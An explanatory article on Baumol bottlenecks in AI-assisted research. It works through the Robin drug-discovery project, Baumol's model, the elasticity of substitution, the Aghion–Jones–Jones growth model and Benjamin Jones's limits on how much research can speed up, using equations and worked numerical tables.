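# Baumol bottlenecks in research: how tasks AI cannot do on its own limit the speed of discovery

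## The question and the economics behind it

A Baumol bottleneck is a part of a process that stays slow or expensive while the other parts get cheaper, until it makes up most of the cost and limits the speed of the whole process. It is named after the economist William Baumol, who described the mechanism in 1967 to explain why colleges, theatres and city governments kept getting more expensive. Half a century later, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to artificial intelligence, arguing that an economy can automate nearly everything and still grow slowly if the few tasks left to people are essential. The same reasoning applies to research, where AI systems now search the literature, write code, analyse data and draft papers, while people mostly still decide what to study, handle the samples and sign off on the results. Economists and AI researchers disagree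 about how much faster discovery can go while people still do these tasks, and about how long that will remain the case.

A project on eye disease shows how AI and people can divide research work. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of AI agents, also called Robin, built at FutureHouse, a San Francisco organisation that aims to automate scientific discovery. The researchers gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin went through 151 papers, proposed ten disease mechanisms and chose one treatment strategy, which was to get certain cells at the back of the eye to engulf more debris. It then went through about 400 more papers and listed 30 existing drugs to try. The researchers took the top five candidates from Robin's ranking, replaced the test material it had suggested with one they could get,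 ran the assay (a laboratory test, here on cultured cells) and uploaded the data. Robin's analysis agent processed the data, and a second round of ten drugs turned up ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that, according to the researchers, nobody had proposed for this disease.

*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) goes a little far in calling the project's intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". People named the disease and changed the assay, and the analysis agent depended heavily on prompts that domain experts wrote. People also analysed the data. For ripasudil, the agent found a 7.5-fold increase in uptake and the human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Both are increases, but a drug developer would treat them as quite different results, so someone has to work out which one to believe. The drug also still has to go through preclinical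 tests and clinical trials for this use, as Nature Asia noted when *Nature* published the work in May 2026.

In a simplified project of the same sort, with invented numbers, choosing the question takes one week of a person's time, reading and analysis take five, the assay three, writing two and approval one. At $4,000 a week, the 12 weeks cost $48,000. Suppose AI makes the reading, analysis and writing instant and free. The project now takes five weeks and costs $20,000, so the old budget pays for 2.4 projects instead of one. This factor of 2.4 is the speedup, meaning the rise in the rate of research progress with the budget held fixed. The gain is large, but an AI model that is even better at analysis would add nothing to it, because people do all the work in the remaining five weeks.

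### Baumol's argument

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into activities in which output per hour of labour keeps rising and activities in which it rises only occasionally. Manufacturing is the obvious example of the first kind, since buyers of an air conditioner don't care how many hours of work went into it. His example of the other extreme was a half-hour horn quintet, which takes five players a total of two and a half hours of labour, and the audience would object to any attempt to reduce that.

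He then assumed that wages in the two sectors move together, because workers can change jobs and no sector can lag behind forever. If productivity and wages in the factory both rise 2% a year, the labour cost of an air conditioner doesn't change. The horn players' wages also rise 2% a year, but their output doesn't, so the concert costs 2% more every year.

The same arithmetic applies in a laboratory. Suppose each project needs one analysis and one assay, and each takes an hour at a wage of $50. Productivity in analysis doubles repeatedly, which raises the wage, while the assay always takes an hour.

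| Doublings of analysis productivity | Cost of the analysis | Cost of the assay | Assay's share of spending | Hours of labour per project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $50 | $50 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | $50 | $100 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 2 | $50 | $200 | 80% | 1.25 |
| 3 | $50 | $400 | 89% | 1.125 |
| 4 | $50 | $800 | 94% | 1.06 |
| 10 | $50 | $51,200 | 99.9% | 1.001 |

The climb in the fourth column is the Baumol effect: the activity that doesn't improve takes up a growing share of the total. The project takes fewer hours of work after each doubling, but each doubling saves less than the last. The first saves half an hour per project, the fourth about four minutes, and the tenth three and a half seconds. Baumol proved more generally that if an economy keeps the outputs of its two sectors in a fixed ratio, more and more of its workers end up in the stagnant sector, and with a constant labour force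 its growth rate drifts down towards zero.

This result depends on the fixed ratio, as Baumol knew. He also worked out what happens when buyers respond to prices strongly enough that total spending on each product stays constant. The stagnant sector's output then shrinks relative to the other sector's and may eventually vanish, which was how he explained what had happened to stately homes and was happening to hand-worked furniture. He also noted that mass media had created close substitutes for live performance, with spectacular gains in productivity. Whether the slow activity comes to take up most of the budget therefore depends on whether people can make do with less of it. In the laboratory, that depends on whether more and better analysis can substitute for an assay.

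### Research as a set of tasks

To put that in a formula, economists break research into tasks, which are the steps a project needs. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, lists defining the question, collecting and analysing data and writing up the results, and notes that the steps can be divided as finely as one likes. Machines took over some of them long ago. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, count typing papers, ordering supplies, solving mathematical problems and sequencing genomes among the research tasks that automation and better technology had already helped with. Here, an automated task is one that machines do entirely. β is the fraction of research tasks that are automated, and the remaining 1 − β are human tasks.

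The idea production function turns the output of all these tasks into new ideas per year. Apart from the choice of letters, Benjamin Jones writes it like this:

$$\dot{A} = \zeta A^{\varphi}\left[\int_0^1 x(j)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,dj\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

*A* is the stock of knowledge, or some outcome that research improves, such as survival with a particular cancer. The dotted *A* is the amount added per year, *x*(*j*) is the output of task *j*, and ζ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge helps or hinders further discovery; when φ is below 1, steady research effort yields a falling growth rate. The bracket combines the tasks in a way that depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

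An example with two tasks shows the effect of σ. Suppose analysis and assays have equal weight and both start at an output of 1, so total output is also 1. Analysis then becomes a thousand times more productive, while assays stay the same. At σ = 2, total output is (½√1000 + ½)², or 266. At σ = 1, the formula becomes √(1,000 × 1), and output is about 32. At σ = 0.5, it becomes 1 ÷ (½ ÷ 1,000 + ½), and output is just under 2.

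| σ | Output when analysis rises from 1 to 1,000 | Output when analysis is unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 266 | unlimited |
| 1 | 32 | unlimited |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| close to 0 | 1.0 | 1 |

When the elasticity of substitution is above 1, the tasks are substitutes. A laboratory with enough analysis can get by with hardly any assays, and progress in analysis alone can raise total output without limit. Below 1, the tasks are complements and every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti (2026) note in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that even infinite output of some tasks then leaves total production finite. The assay is in this case a weak link, an essential task whose low output limits total output. At exactly 1, a thousandfold gain in one task still raises total output a good deal, but by far less than a thousandfold.

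A bottleneck exists whenever σ is below 1, but how much it limits research depends on the value of σ and on whether staff move to the bottlenecked task. The ceiling is 2 at σ = 0.5 but 16 at σ = 0.8, and a sixteenfold speedup of science would be historic. The table also holds the number of assay staff fixed. If everyone who used to do analysis retrained and ran assays, assay output would double, and the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would rise from 2 to 4.

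The weak-link image comes partly from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after its rubber seals, the O-rings, turned brittle in the cold. The accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, in which the weakest part of a process limits all of it (Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026). Computers are the usual modern example. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that a desktop machine has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer inverts a matrix (a routine step in statistics) almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In slides for a talk of the same title, Jones (2026) adds that information technology still earns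 only a few percent of US value added, because its price fell about as fast as its use spread. One would expect this pattern if σ is below 1. But this evidence is about a whole economy, and σ in a cancer laboratory could be higher or lower.

### Why a task stays human

A research task can stay with people because machines can't do it, because machines can do it but cost more, or because a rule forbids handing it over. At any given time, all three kinds of task count towards 1 − β in the same way, but the reason matters a great deal for what happens next.

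A task that machines can't do limits research only until somebody builds a machine that can do it, and that can happen suddenly. Robin produced outlines of experiments, and people had to turn them into exact laboratory protocols and carry them out. Other groups have already combined AI planning with robotic execution. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a collaboration in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for the automated laboratory of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. At one point the model specified a negative volume of water, and the technicians noticed. One could cite this as proof that people are still necessary or that they had little left to do. Either way, it would be rash to assume that running assays will always require people.

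In the cost case, a laboratory uses the machine only if it delivers more output per dollar than a person does, a rule that Benjamin Jones and Jones and Tonetti both build into their models. Suppose a technician earns $50 an hour and runs ten assays an hour, while a robot costs $400 an hour and runs 60. The technician delivers 0.2 assays per dollar and the robot 0.15, so the technician keeps the job even though the robot is six times faster. The robot becomes the better choice once it costs less than $300 an hour, or once the technician earns more than about $67. The second change is Baumol's mechanism, in which progress elsewhere raises wages in the tasks that haven't improved, and the higher wages make those tasks worth automating. A limit that rests on cost therefore tends to weaken over time, at a speed that depends on the task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) finds, for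 computer vision, that more complex tasks need more data, computing power and model parameters to reach comparable performance.

Some limits on research come from institutional rules, and a better or cheaper AI model does not remove them. Benjamin Jones mentions that an economist who wants to use US administrative data has to get the project approved by the Census Bureau and, at the end, complete a disclosure process. An AI system could draft the application in a minute, but the Bureau would still have to approve the project. The limit lasts until the institution changes its procedure, which could take decades or happen with one decision. It could also become stricter if a flood of AI-written applications led an agency to add checks.

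Two fields with the same β today can therefore have very different prospects. If people must do certain tasks in one field until robots improve, and in the other until the law changes, a forecast of AI capabilities is some help in predicting the first field's progress but very little help with the second's.

### Speed and cost

The examples so far have treated time and money as interchangeable, which is nearly true for a project made up only of working weeks. Real projects also involve waiting. Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that the true bottlenecks in biomedical science are physical, institutional and human, and puts the time to get a grant funded at 12 to 18 months. If the invented project above first has to wait 15 months, about 65 weeks, for a grant, it takes 77 weeks from application to approved result without AI and 70 weeks with it. AI cuts the cost of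 the work by 58% but the time to the result by only 9%, because the wait delays the result while adding almost nothing to the budget.

A step can also limit the cost of research without limiting its speed. A screen of a thousand compounds may need many technician hours, but ten technicians can do it in a tenth of the time that one would need, for the same total wage bill. A laboratory with enough money can therefore get the answer quickly, though the screen is still expensive. Hiring more people doesn't shorten other steps. In Robin's assay, for example, the cells sat with the drug for one hour and with the test beads for three more, and extra technicians could not have reduced that time.

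The research budget in Benjamin Jones's model consists of machines and labour, so the model leaves out delays that use neither. A speedup calculated from cost shares will therefore be too optimistic wherever waiting matters. How much it matters depends on how projects connect. A laboratory that submits a grant application every month can receive a decision every month, even if each one takes more than a year, so the wait delays its results without reducing their number. Waiting slows research more when one result has to come in before the next piece of work can begin. Robin, for example, drew up its second list of drugs from the first round's data, so it had nothing to analyse until people had finished those assays.

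## The Aghion–Jones–Jones result applied to research

The idea production function describes how tasks combine, but calculating a growth rate from it also requires specifying how many people and machines work on each task. Aghion and colleagues did this in a paper they first circulated in October 2017 and published as a book chapter in 2019. Charles Jones has since marked the chapter's errors in his own copy. Most are misprints, but one is a faulty step in a proof.

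### Zeira's model

The authors started from a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which a worker produces one unit of any task that nobody has automated yet, and a unit of capital (machinery) produces one unit of any task that somebody has. Zeira multiplied the tasks together, which amounts to setting σ at 1. Total output is then

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and α reflects how many of the tasks machines do. If the economy invests a constant fraction of its output in new machines, output per worker grows in the long run at *g*/(1 − α), where *g* is the growth rate of *A*. With *g* at 1%, raising α from one third to two thirds raises long-run growth from 1.5% to 3%, because extra output buys extra machines, and those now do more of the work.

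Aghion and colleagues point out that this prediction doesn't fit the twentieth century, when automation continued throughout but US growth and capital's share of income stayed roughly stable. They kept Zeira's tasks but made σ less than 1, then applied the same structure to research.

### From tasks to machines and researchers

Let *S* be the number of researchers, and measure *K* so that one unit of machinery matches one researcher at any automated task. Machines spread evenly over the automated tasks and researchers over the human ones, so each automated task gets *K*/β and each human task gets *S*/(1 − β). Leaving out the scale constant, new ideas per year are

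$$\dot{A} = A^{\varphi}\left[\beta\left(\frac{K}{\beta}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\beta)\left(\frac{S}{1-\beta}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Collecting the β terms gives a shorter version:

$$\dot{A} = A^{\varphi}F(BK,\,CS), \qquad B = \beta^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}, \qquad C = (1-\beta)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

*F* combines its inputs in the same way as before, but has only two of them. When β rises, *C* rises and *B* falls. Automation therefore has the same effect on *F* as hiring more researchers and scrapping some of the machines, which is the reverse of what one might expect.

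The reason is that automation concentrates people on fewer tasks. Suppose 100 researchers share ten equal tasks, ten people to a task. If machines take over five tasks, each remaining task gets 20 people, and if they take over eight, each gets 50. Meanwhile, a fixed stock of machines has to cover more tasks.

At σ = 0.5, *C* is 1/(1 − β)², which equals 4 when machines do half the tasks and 16 when they do three quarters. Halving the human tasks therefore quadruples *CS*, or effective research. Effective research doubles once because each human task has twice as many people, and again because half as many human tasks limit the total.

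The full gain requires plenty of machines. This table shows the output of *F* for 100 researchers at σ = 0.5.

| Units of machinery | Machines do 50% of tasks | Machines do 75% of tasks | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 364 | 842 | 2.32 times |
| 10,000 | 396 | 1,468 | 3.71 times |
| 100,000 | 400 | 1,586 | 3.97 times |
| unlimited | 400 | 1,600 | 4 times |

With only 100 units of machinery there would be no gain, because at β = 50% every task already has the same input. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) state the general condition that an automated task must get at least as much machinery as a human task gets labour, because otherwise it is inefficient to take people off the task.

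If machinery keeps growing relative to effective research, researchers become the scarce input and *F* approaches *CS*. New ideas per year are then proportional to *A*^φ × *CS*, and the growth rate of ideas is

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \frac{CS}{A^{1-\varphi}}$$

The results for σ below 1 and incomplete automation follow from this fraction.

### A one-time advance in automation

Suppose β rises once and then stays constant, as it might if AI took over data analysis but no other tasks. *C* then also jumps once and stays constant. Growth is steady only if the numerator and denominator of the fraction grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at a rate *n*, this means ideas grow at *n*/(1 − φ). This rate does not depend on *C*, so the automation raises the level of ideas but not their long-run growth rate (a level effect).

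If φ = −2, a value discussed below, the denominator is *A*³, so each time knowledge doubles, keeping the same growth rate takes eight times as much research effort. If the number of researchers grows 3% a year, ideas grow at a steady 1% a year. In year 0 of this example, machines start doing half of the tasks that humans had been doing. With σ at 0.5 and abundant machinery, effective research quadruples.

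| Years since the advance | Growth rate of ideas | Ideas relative to the path without the advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.0% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.3% | 1.21 |
| 25 | 1.5% | 1.37 |
| 50 | 1.2% | 1.49 |
| 100 | 1.04% | 1.57 |
| long run | 1.0% | 1.59 |

Research is 4 times as fast on the first day, but the speedup fades as the easier discoveries run out. The stock of ideas ends up 4^(1/3), or about 1.59, times as high as it would have been without the speedup. That is still a large gain, equal to about 46 years of growth at 1% a year. But projecting the first year's speedup forward would badly overestimate progress in the second half of the century.

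At φ = 1 the denominator is always 1, so the growth rate is *CS*. With a constant number of researchers, the same advance quadruples growth permanently, which is a growth effect. But hiring more researchers would also raise growth permanently. Trammell and Korinek note that technology has advanced at a roughly constant rate in frontier economies for more than a century, although the number of researchers has grown greatly. A value of φ below 1 is one explanation for that.

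### Automation that continues

Now let machines take over a constant fraction *q* of the remaining human tasks each year. The human share, 1 − β, shrinks at the rate *q* without ever reaching zero. Since *C* is that share raised to the power −1/(1 − σ), it grows at *q*/(1 − σ). Effective research grows at this rate plus *n*, and the long-run growth rate of ideas becomes

$$g_A = \frac{\dfrac{q}{1-\sigma} + n}{1-\varphi}$$

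With σ = 0.5, φ = −2, *q* = 3% and no growth in the number of researchers, this gives (6% + 0) ÷ 3, or 2% a year. This matches the one-time case, in which each halving of the human share eventually multiplies ideas by 1.59. A share that falls 3% a year halves about every 23 years, and growth by a factor of 1.59 every 23 years is 2% a year.

A fixed group of researchers can therefore sustain exponential growth at this φ, but only while automation continues. If automation stops, growth starts to fade again. Aghion and colleagues ask in later slides whether automation can replace population growth as the source of new ideas, and answer "Maybe!"

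The answer depends heavily on σ and φ. The table keeps *q* at 3% and the number of researchers constant.

| σ | Growth of effective research | Growth of ideas at φ = −2 | Growth of ideas at φ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| close to 0 | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 3.75% | 1.25% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 2% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 5% | 30% |

The formula holds only if machinery grows faster than effective research, which is a problem for the φ = −2 column. The 2% example there needs machinery to grow by more than 6% a year. In the paper's model, people pay for machines out of output, and when the workforce is constant, output grows only as fast as ideas, at 2%. A footnote in the paper gives positive φ as a case in which the condition holds. At φ = −2, the extra machinery has to come from outside the model. Otherwise, machines become the scarce input, automating further tasks stops helping, and growth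 gradually falls towards zero.

This may not be much of a worry for computing at present. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the stock of computing power in Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. But research also uses other machines, and every automated task needs enough of the right kind.

The paper has a similar result for the production of ordinary goods. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100%, but capital's share of income levels off at around one third. The other two thirds goes to people, even though the fraction of tasks they do approaches zero.

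### Full automation and the two kinds of growth explosion

If β reaches 1, no task needs a researcher, so *S* and *C* drop out of the equation and new ideas per year are *K* × *A*^φ. More ideas then raise output, some of the extra output is used to build machines, and the machines find more ideas.

If machinery simply grew in proportion to ideas, the growth rate would be proportional to *A*^φ. In suitable units the solution is

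$$A(t) = \left(A_0^{-\varphi} - \varphi t\right)^{-1/\varphi}$$

When φ is positive, the bracket reaches zero at time 1/(φ*g*₀), where *g*₀ is the initial growth rate, and *A* passes every finite value before then. With φ = 0.5 and initial growth of 2% a year, this takes 100 years. The first doubling of knowledge takes 29 years, the second 21, the third 15 and the fourth 10, and infinitely many more occur in the remaining 25 years.

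Machinery doesn't grow in exact proportion to ideas, so the paper also solves the two equations together. Aghion and colleagues show that ideas must grow faster than machinery, though a margin note in the corrected copy adds "at least eventually." In suitable units the two growth rates multiply to *A*^φ, so the larger one, the growth rate of ideas, must exceed *A*^(φ/2). That is enough for the stock of ideas to become infinite in finite time.

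"Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" distinguishes two types of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without limit but are finite on any given date. This happens, for example, if machines do every task in producing goods while technology improves at a steady rate set outside the model. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a particular date. Some writers who predict a "singularity" for a particular year mean the start of a Type I explosion and others mean the date at which output becomes infinite in a Type II, so their dates are not comparable.

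The infinity should not be read literally, because Aghion and colleagues list things that would prevent it, including limits that remain when machines do everything. Computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while thermodynamics limits what a power plant can achieve. With σ below 1, a slow task limits overall progress just as much when a machine does it as when a person does, so full automation may remove the human bottleneck but leave another.

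### How much depends on φ

At φ = 0, fully automated research yields steady growth. When φ is negative, the growth rate falls over time, even though machines do all the research and accumulate as output grows. Whether research automation alone can cause explosive growth therefore depends on the sign of φ.

Trammell and Korinek collect estimates of the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. If twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, this ratio equals 1/(1 − φ), so each estimate implies a value of φ.

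| Field and estimate | Growth of technology per 1% growth in research effort | Implied φ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole economy (Bloom and co-authors) | about 1/3% | −2 |
| Same, allowing for lower average ability as research expands (Ekerdt and Wu) | about 3/5% | −0.7 |
| AI software (Eth and Davidson) | above 1% | above 0 |
| Semiconductors | about 5% | 0.8 |

The semiconductor figure rests on the generous assumption that chip research got no help from other industries. Even so, the estimates in the table differ enough to change the conclusion. The whole-economy estimate rules out an explosion from automating research alone, but the estimates for chips and AI software imply that one could happen in those fields.

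For the whole economy, Trammell and Korinek calculate that letting capital substitute freely for researchers would raise long-run growth from one third to one half of the population growth rate. This increase is modest, but they also expect a temporary period of rapid growth during the transition, as more machinery is put into research, and that could speed up the automation of everything else. If machines also did all the work of producing goods, their model would give explosive growth at any φ, because machines could then multiply without new ideas.

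It also matters why φ is low, and Aghion and colleagues distinguish between two explanations. One is that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can contribute, a problem that an AI able to absorb far more of the literature might escape. The other is that people have already made the easy discoveries. In their analogy, AI may solve "a problem with the fishermen" without changing what is in the pond. A φ estimated from human research may therefore be too low for machines, though the evidence collected here doesn't show by how much.

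### When σ is exactly 1

With σ at 1, an explosion no longer requires machines to do everything. Tasks multiply together as in Zeira's model, and new ideas per year are *K*^β × *S*^λ × *A*^φ, where λ measures the contribution of researchers. Goods output is *A*^η × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α), where α is the fraction of goods tasks that machines do and η measures how strongly ideas raise output. (The chapter writes σ for η, but it is unrelated to the elasticity of substitution.) With a fixed population, a Type II explosion occurs if

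$$\gamma = \frac{\eta}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\beta}{1-\varphi} > 1$$

The first factor is the percentage by which machinery eventually rises when ideas rise by 1%, and the second is the percentage by which ideas rise when machinery rises by 1%. Their product, γ, determines whether a gain in ideas, by raising machinery, leads to a larger or smaller further gain in ideas. If α, β and φ are all one half and η is 1, then γ is 2, and output becomes infinite in finite time even though people still do half the tasks in both laboratories and factories.

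The original proof of this result was faulty. The economist Philip Trammell found the mistake and supplied a correct proof. Charles Jones then published a cleaner one in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026), which ChatGPT 5.2 Pro had produced in answer to his question. This proof replaces *K* and *A* with *K*^(1−α) and *A*^(1−φ) to remove each variable's diminishing returns in its own growth equation. Each new variable then grows in proportion to a power of the other, apart from the wear on machines, which is too weak to prevent the explosion. The product of the two powers is γ. Eliminating one variable leaves an equation in which the other grows at least as fast as some power of itself, and this power is greater than 1 exactly when γ is.

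So the condition in the printed chapter is correct, but it isn't easy to satisfy. If φ is −2 and the other values stay the same, γ falls from 2 to one third. With η at 1, γ could then exceed 1 only if machines also did more than two thirds of the tasks in goods production, however much research was automated.

The contrast between σ = 1 and σ below 1 is also less stark than it sounds. In the earlier example of analysis and assays, output at σ = 0.99 would have a ceiling of 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹. The theorem still holds, but that ceiling is too high to limit any laboratory.

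### The premises

Aghion and colleagues prove that if σ is below 1, some fixed share of research tasks stays human, and machinery keeps outgrowing effective research, then progress eventually becomes proportional to the effective number of researchers, and growth doesn't explode. The proof doesn't show when this happens or imply that growth will be slow. In the version with continuing automation, the same formula gives growth of 30% a year for one pair of values in the table. The stock of ideas also has no permanent ceiling, even if β never rises again.

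Aghion, Jones and Jones assume the condition on σ, but they give a reason for it. They argue that if σ were above 1, ordinary capital accumulation would produce explosive growth under fairly general conditions, even without new automation, and this has not happened. The argument works if φ is positive. But at φ = −2, Trammell and Korinek's equations produce no explosion when capital substitutes easily for researchers, so the absence of explosive growth is weak evidence about σ in research. Estimating σ there requires direct evidence on how research steps limit one another.

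The model also assumes a fixed list of tasks, whereas real research acquires new ones. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have built a model in which people invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones. β could then stay constant while automation went on, and the boost from continuing automation would vanish. Trammell and Korinek reply that people have a finite set of capabilities, so once machines match all of them, they can do the new tasks too.

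In the model, researchers are interchangeable. A statistician whose work is automated moves at once to designing experiments or handling cells, and does it as well as anyone already there. Much of the gain depends on this interchangeability. If the displaced researchers in the worked example left science instead, halving the human tasks would double effective research rather than quadruple it.

The model also assumes that twice as many people on a task get twice as much done. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* challenges a related assumption in standard growth models, that each doubling of effective researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion no matter how many there already are. Extra researchers help only to the extent that they can divide the work into useful pieces, do them at the same time and combine the results. Epoch AI still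 considers a technological explosion probable if machines take over research and development.

In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues model an incentive problem. Each innovation needs a first step that machines can do and a second that requires human research, and each displaces the one before. Faster machines shorten the time an innovator can profit before being displaced, so firms have less reason to pay for the human step. In the extreme case, they stop paying for it and growth dwindles to nothing. The problem applies to companies that depend on temporary monopolies, and would affect a publicly funded laboratory much less.

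The biggest gap is probably *q*, the rate at which machines take over human tasks. Aghion and colleagues set it from outside the model, and concede in their slides that automation happens at "just the right rate". They considered explaining it through research effort, but concluded that nobody knew enough to choose the assumptions. In Jones and Tonetti's model, where firms decide what to automate, growth accelerates only slowly. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. Both findings are consistent with the formula. If *q* rises from 3% to 6% and then 12%, growth in the worked example rises from 2% to 4% and then 8%, provided there are enough machines. If *q* falls to zero, growth fades away.

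## How large a speedup the human tasks allow

The growth formulas cover decades, and their predictions depend mostly on how fast machines take over further tasks. A laboratory planning next year's budget needs to know how much more research the same money can buy while people still have to do some of the work. Benjamin Jones designed his model for this narrower question. Its upper limits range from 1.5 times to many thousands of times, depending on assumptions that look quite similar.

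### The price of a unit of research

In the model, a laboratory has a fixed budget *D* and buys machines and researchers' time at the going prices, dividing the money among the tasks to get as much progress as it can. Machines include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. If a unit of output costs *p* on a machine task and *w* on a human task, progress per year is

$$\dot{A} = \frac{\zeta A^{\varphi} D}{\left[\beta p^{1-\sigma} + (1-\beta)w^{1-\sigma}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}}$$

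The denominator, apart from scale, is the price of one unit of research. The model's three key quantities are the share of tasks that machines do (β), how good they are at those tasks (better machines mean a lower *p*) and the strength of bottlenecks (σ). The cost *p* is an average over all the machine tasks, so a breakthrough on one of them lowers it only a little. If one of ten equal machine tasks became free, *p* would fall by 19% at σ = 0.5.

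Jones suggests estimating these quantities field by field from AI benchmarks. His example is PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, with 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system he cites managed 21% of them, which would put β for this kind of work at about a fifth if the AI also cost less than a person. But a percentage score can make an AI system look more useful than it is. In a talk published as the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones pointed out that 98% is an excellent mark on a mathematics test, but in many projects the missing 2% is enough to ruin the whole project.

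The model's other parameter is *s*, the machine cost share. Labour makes up about two thirds of R&D spending in US and OECD statistics, so Jones mostly sets *s* at one third.

### Better machines at the same tasks

Suppose AI takes over no new tasks, but machines get better at the ones they already do. A 1% improvement speeds up research by *s* times 1%, or a third of 1% at Jones's value. The return falls as machines improve, because machine tasks then take up less of the budget. If machines become *m* times as productive, the speedup is

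$$\left[(1-s) + s\,m^{-(1-\sigma)}\right]^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

As *m* goes to infinity, the machine term vanishes and leaves

$$(1-s)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

Jones usually sets σ to 0.5, which is close to an estimate he co-authored for the median scientific field. If *s* is one third, the limit is 1.5², or 2.25, so even infinitely good machines would only slightly more than double the rate of progress.

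A hypothetical laboratory shows where the square comes from. Machines do half of its tasks, and it spends $500,000 on people and $250,000 on machines. Machine output costs a quarter as much per unit as human output, so half the spending buys twice as much output per task. If human output per task is 1, total output at σ = 0.5 is 1 ÷ (½ ÷ 2 + ½ ÷ 1), or 1.33.

| Stage | Output per machine task | Output per human task | Total output | Speedup |
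| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Machine output becomes free and unlimited | unlimited | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| The laboratory spends the $250,000 it saves on people | unlimited | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |

The laboratory gains a factor of 1.5 from better machines and another 1.5 from hiring, for a total speedup of 2.25. Machines far short of infinitely good would produce most of this speedup. By the same formula, a tenfold improvement gives a speedup of 1.68 and a hundredfold improvement 2.04.

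Even the limit of 2.25 assumes that every machine improves. Much of the non-labour budget goes on buildings, materials and instruments, and a better AI model does not make a telescope cheaper. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, *s*/2 replaces *s* in the formula, and Jones gets a limit of 1.44.

That would still be a big change if it lasted. Jones calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, about a 1.44-fold increase, would bring living standards to about 50 times today's level in 150 years. But a one-time speedup fades when φ is below 1. At φ = −2, a single 1.44-fold speedup would eventually raise the stock of ideas by just 13%, so growth could stay at 2.6% only if more speedups followed.

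### When AI takes over human tasks

The limit rises much faster when people have fewer tasks to do. Let *h* be the fraction of their present tasks that people keep. If machines do all the others, and do them infinitely well, the speedup is

$$\left[h(1-s)\right]^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

At σ = 0.5, Jones gets a maximum speedup of 225 times if AI takes over 90% of the human tasks, and 4 times if it takes over 25%. The other figures in the table come from his formula with different values, but with *s* still at one third.

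| σ | People keep all their tasks | People keep 75% | People keep 50% | People keep 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| close to 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 9 | 225 |
| 2/3 | 3.4 | 8 | 27 | 3,375 |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 32 | 243 | 759,375 |

The spread comes from the exponent, which is 1 when σ is close to 0, 2 at σ = 0.5 and 5 at σ = 0.8. Two people who agree that AI will take over nine tenths of human research work could therefore disagree about the limit by a factor of 50,000. A modest error in σ can matter more than a large error in predicting how clever AI will become.

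The 225 is also very hard to approach. For a finite *m*, the speedup is

$$\left[\frac{1-h(1-\beta)}{\beta}\,s\,m^{-(1-\sigma)} + h(1-s)\right]^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

If machines do half of the tasks at the start and people keep a tenth of theirs, a hundredfold improvement in machine productivity gives a speedup of 59, and a ten-thousandfold improvement gives 188. With so few human tasks left, the speedup differs noticeably between very good machines and perfect ones.

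Instruments and buildings also matter more once AI does most of the human tasks. Jones notes that the largest speedups are harder to reach if AI does only some of the machine tasks, but he doesn't calculate how much harder. Suppose half of present machine spending goes on equipment that never improves, while AI does nine tenths of the human tasks infinitely well. The limit on the speedup at σ = 0.5 then falls from 225 to 18. If AI did all the human tasks, the limit would still be 36, so the equipment is a tighter bottleneck here than the people.

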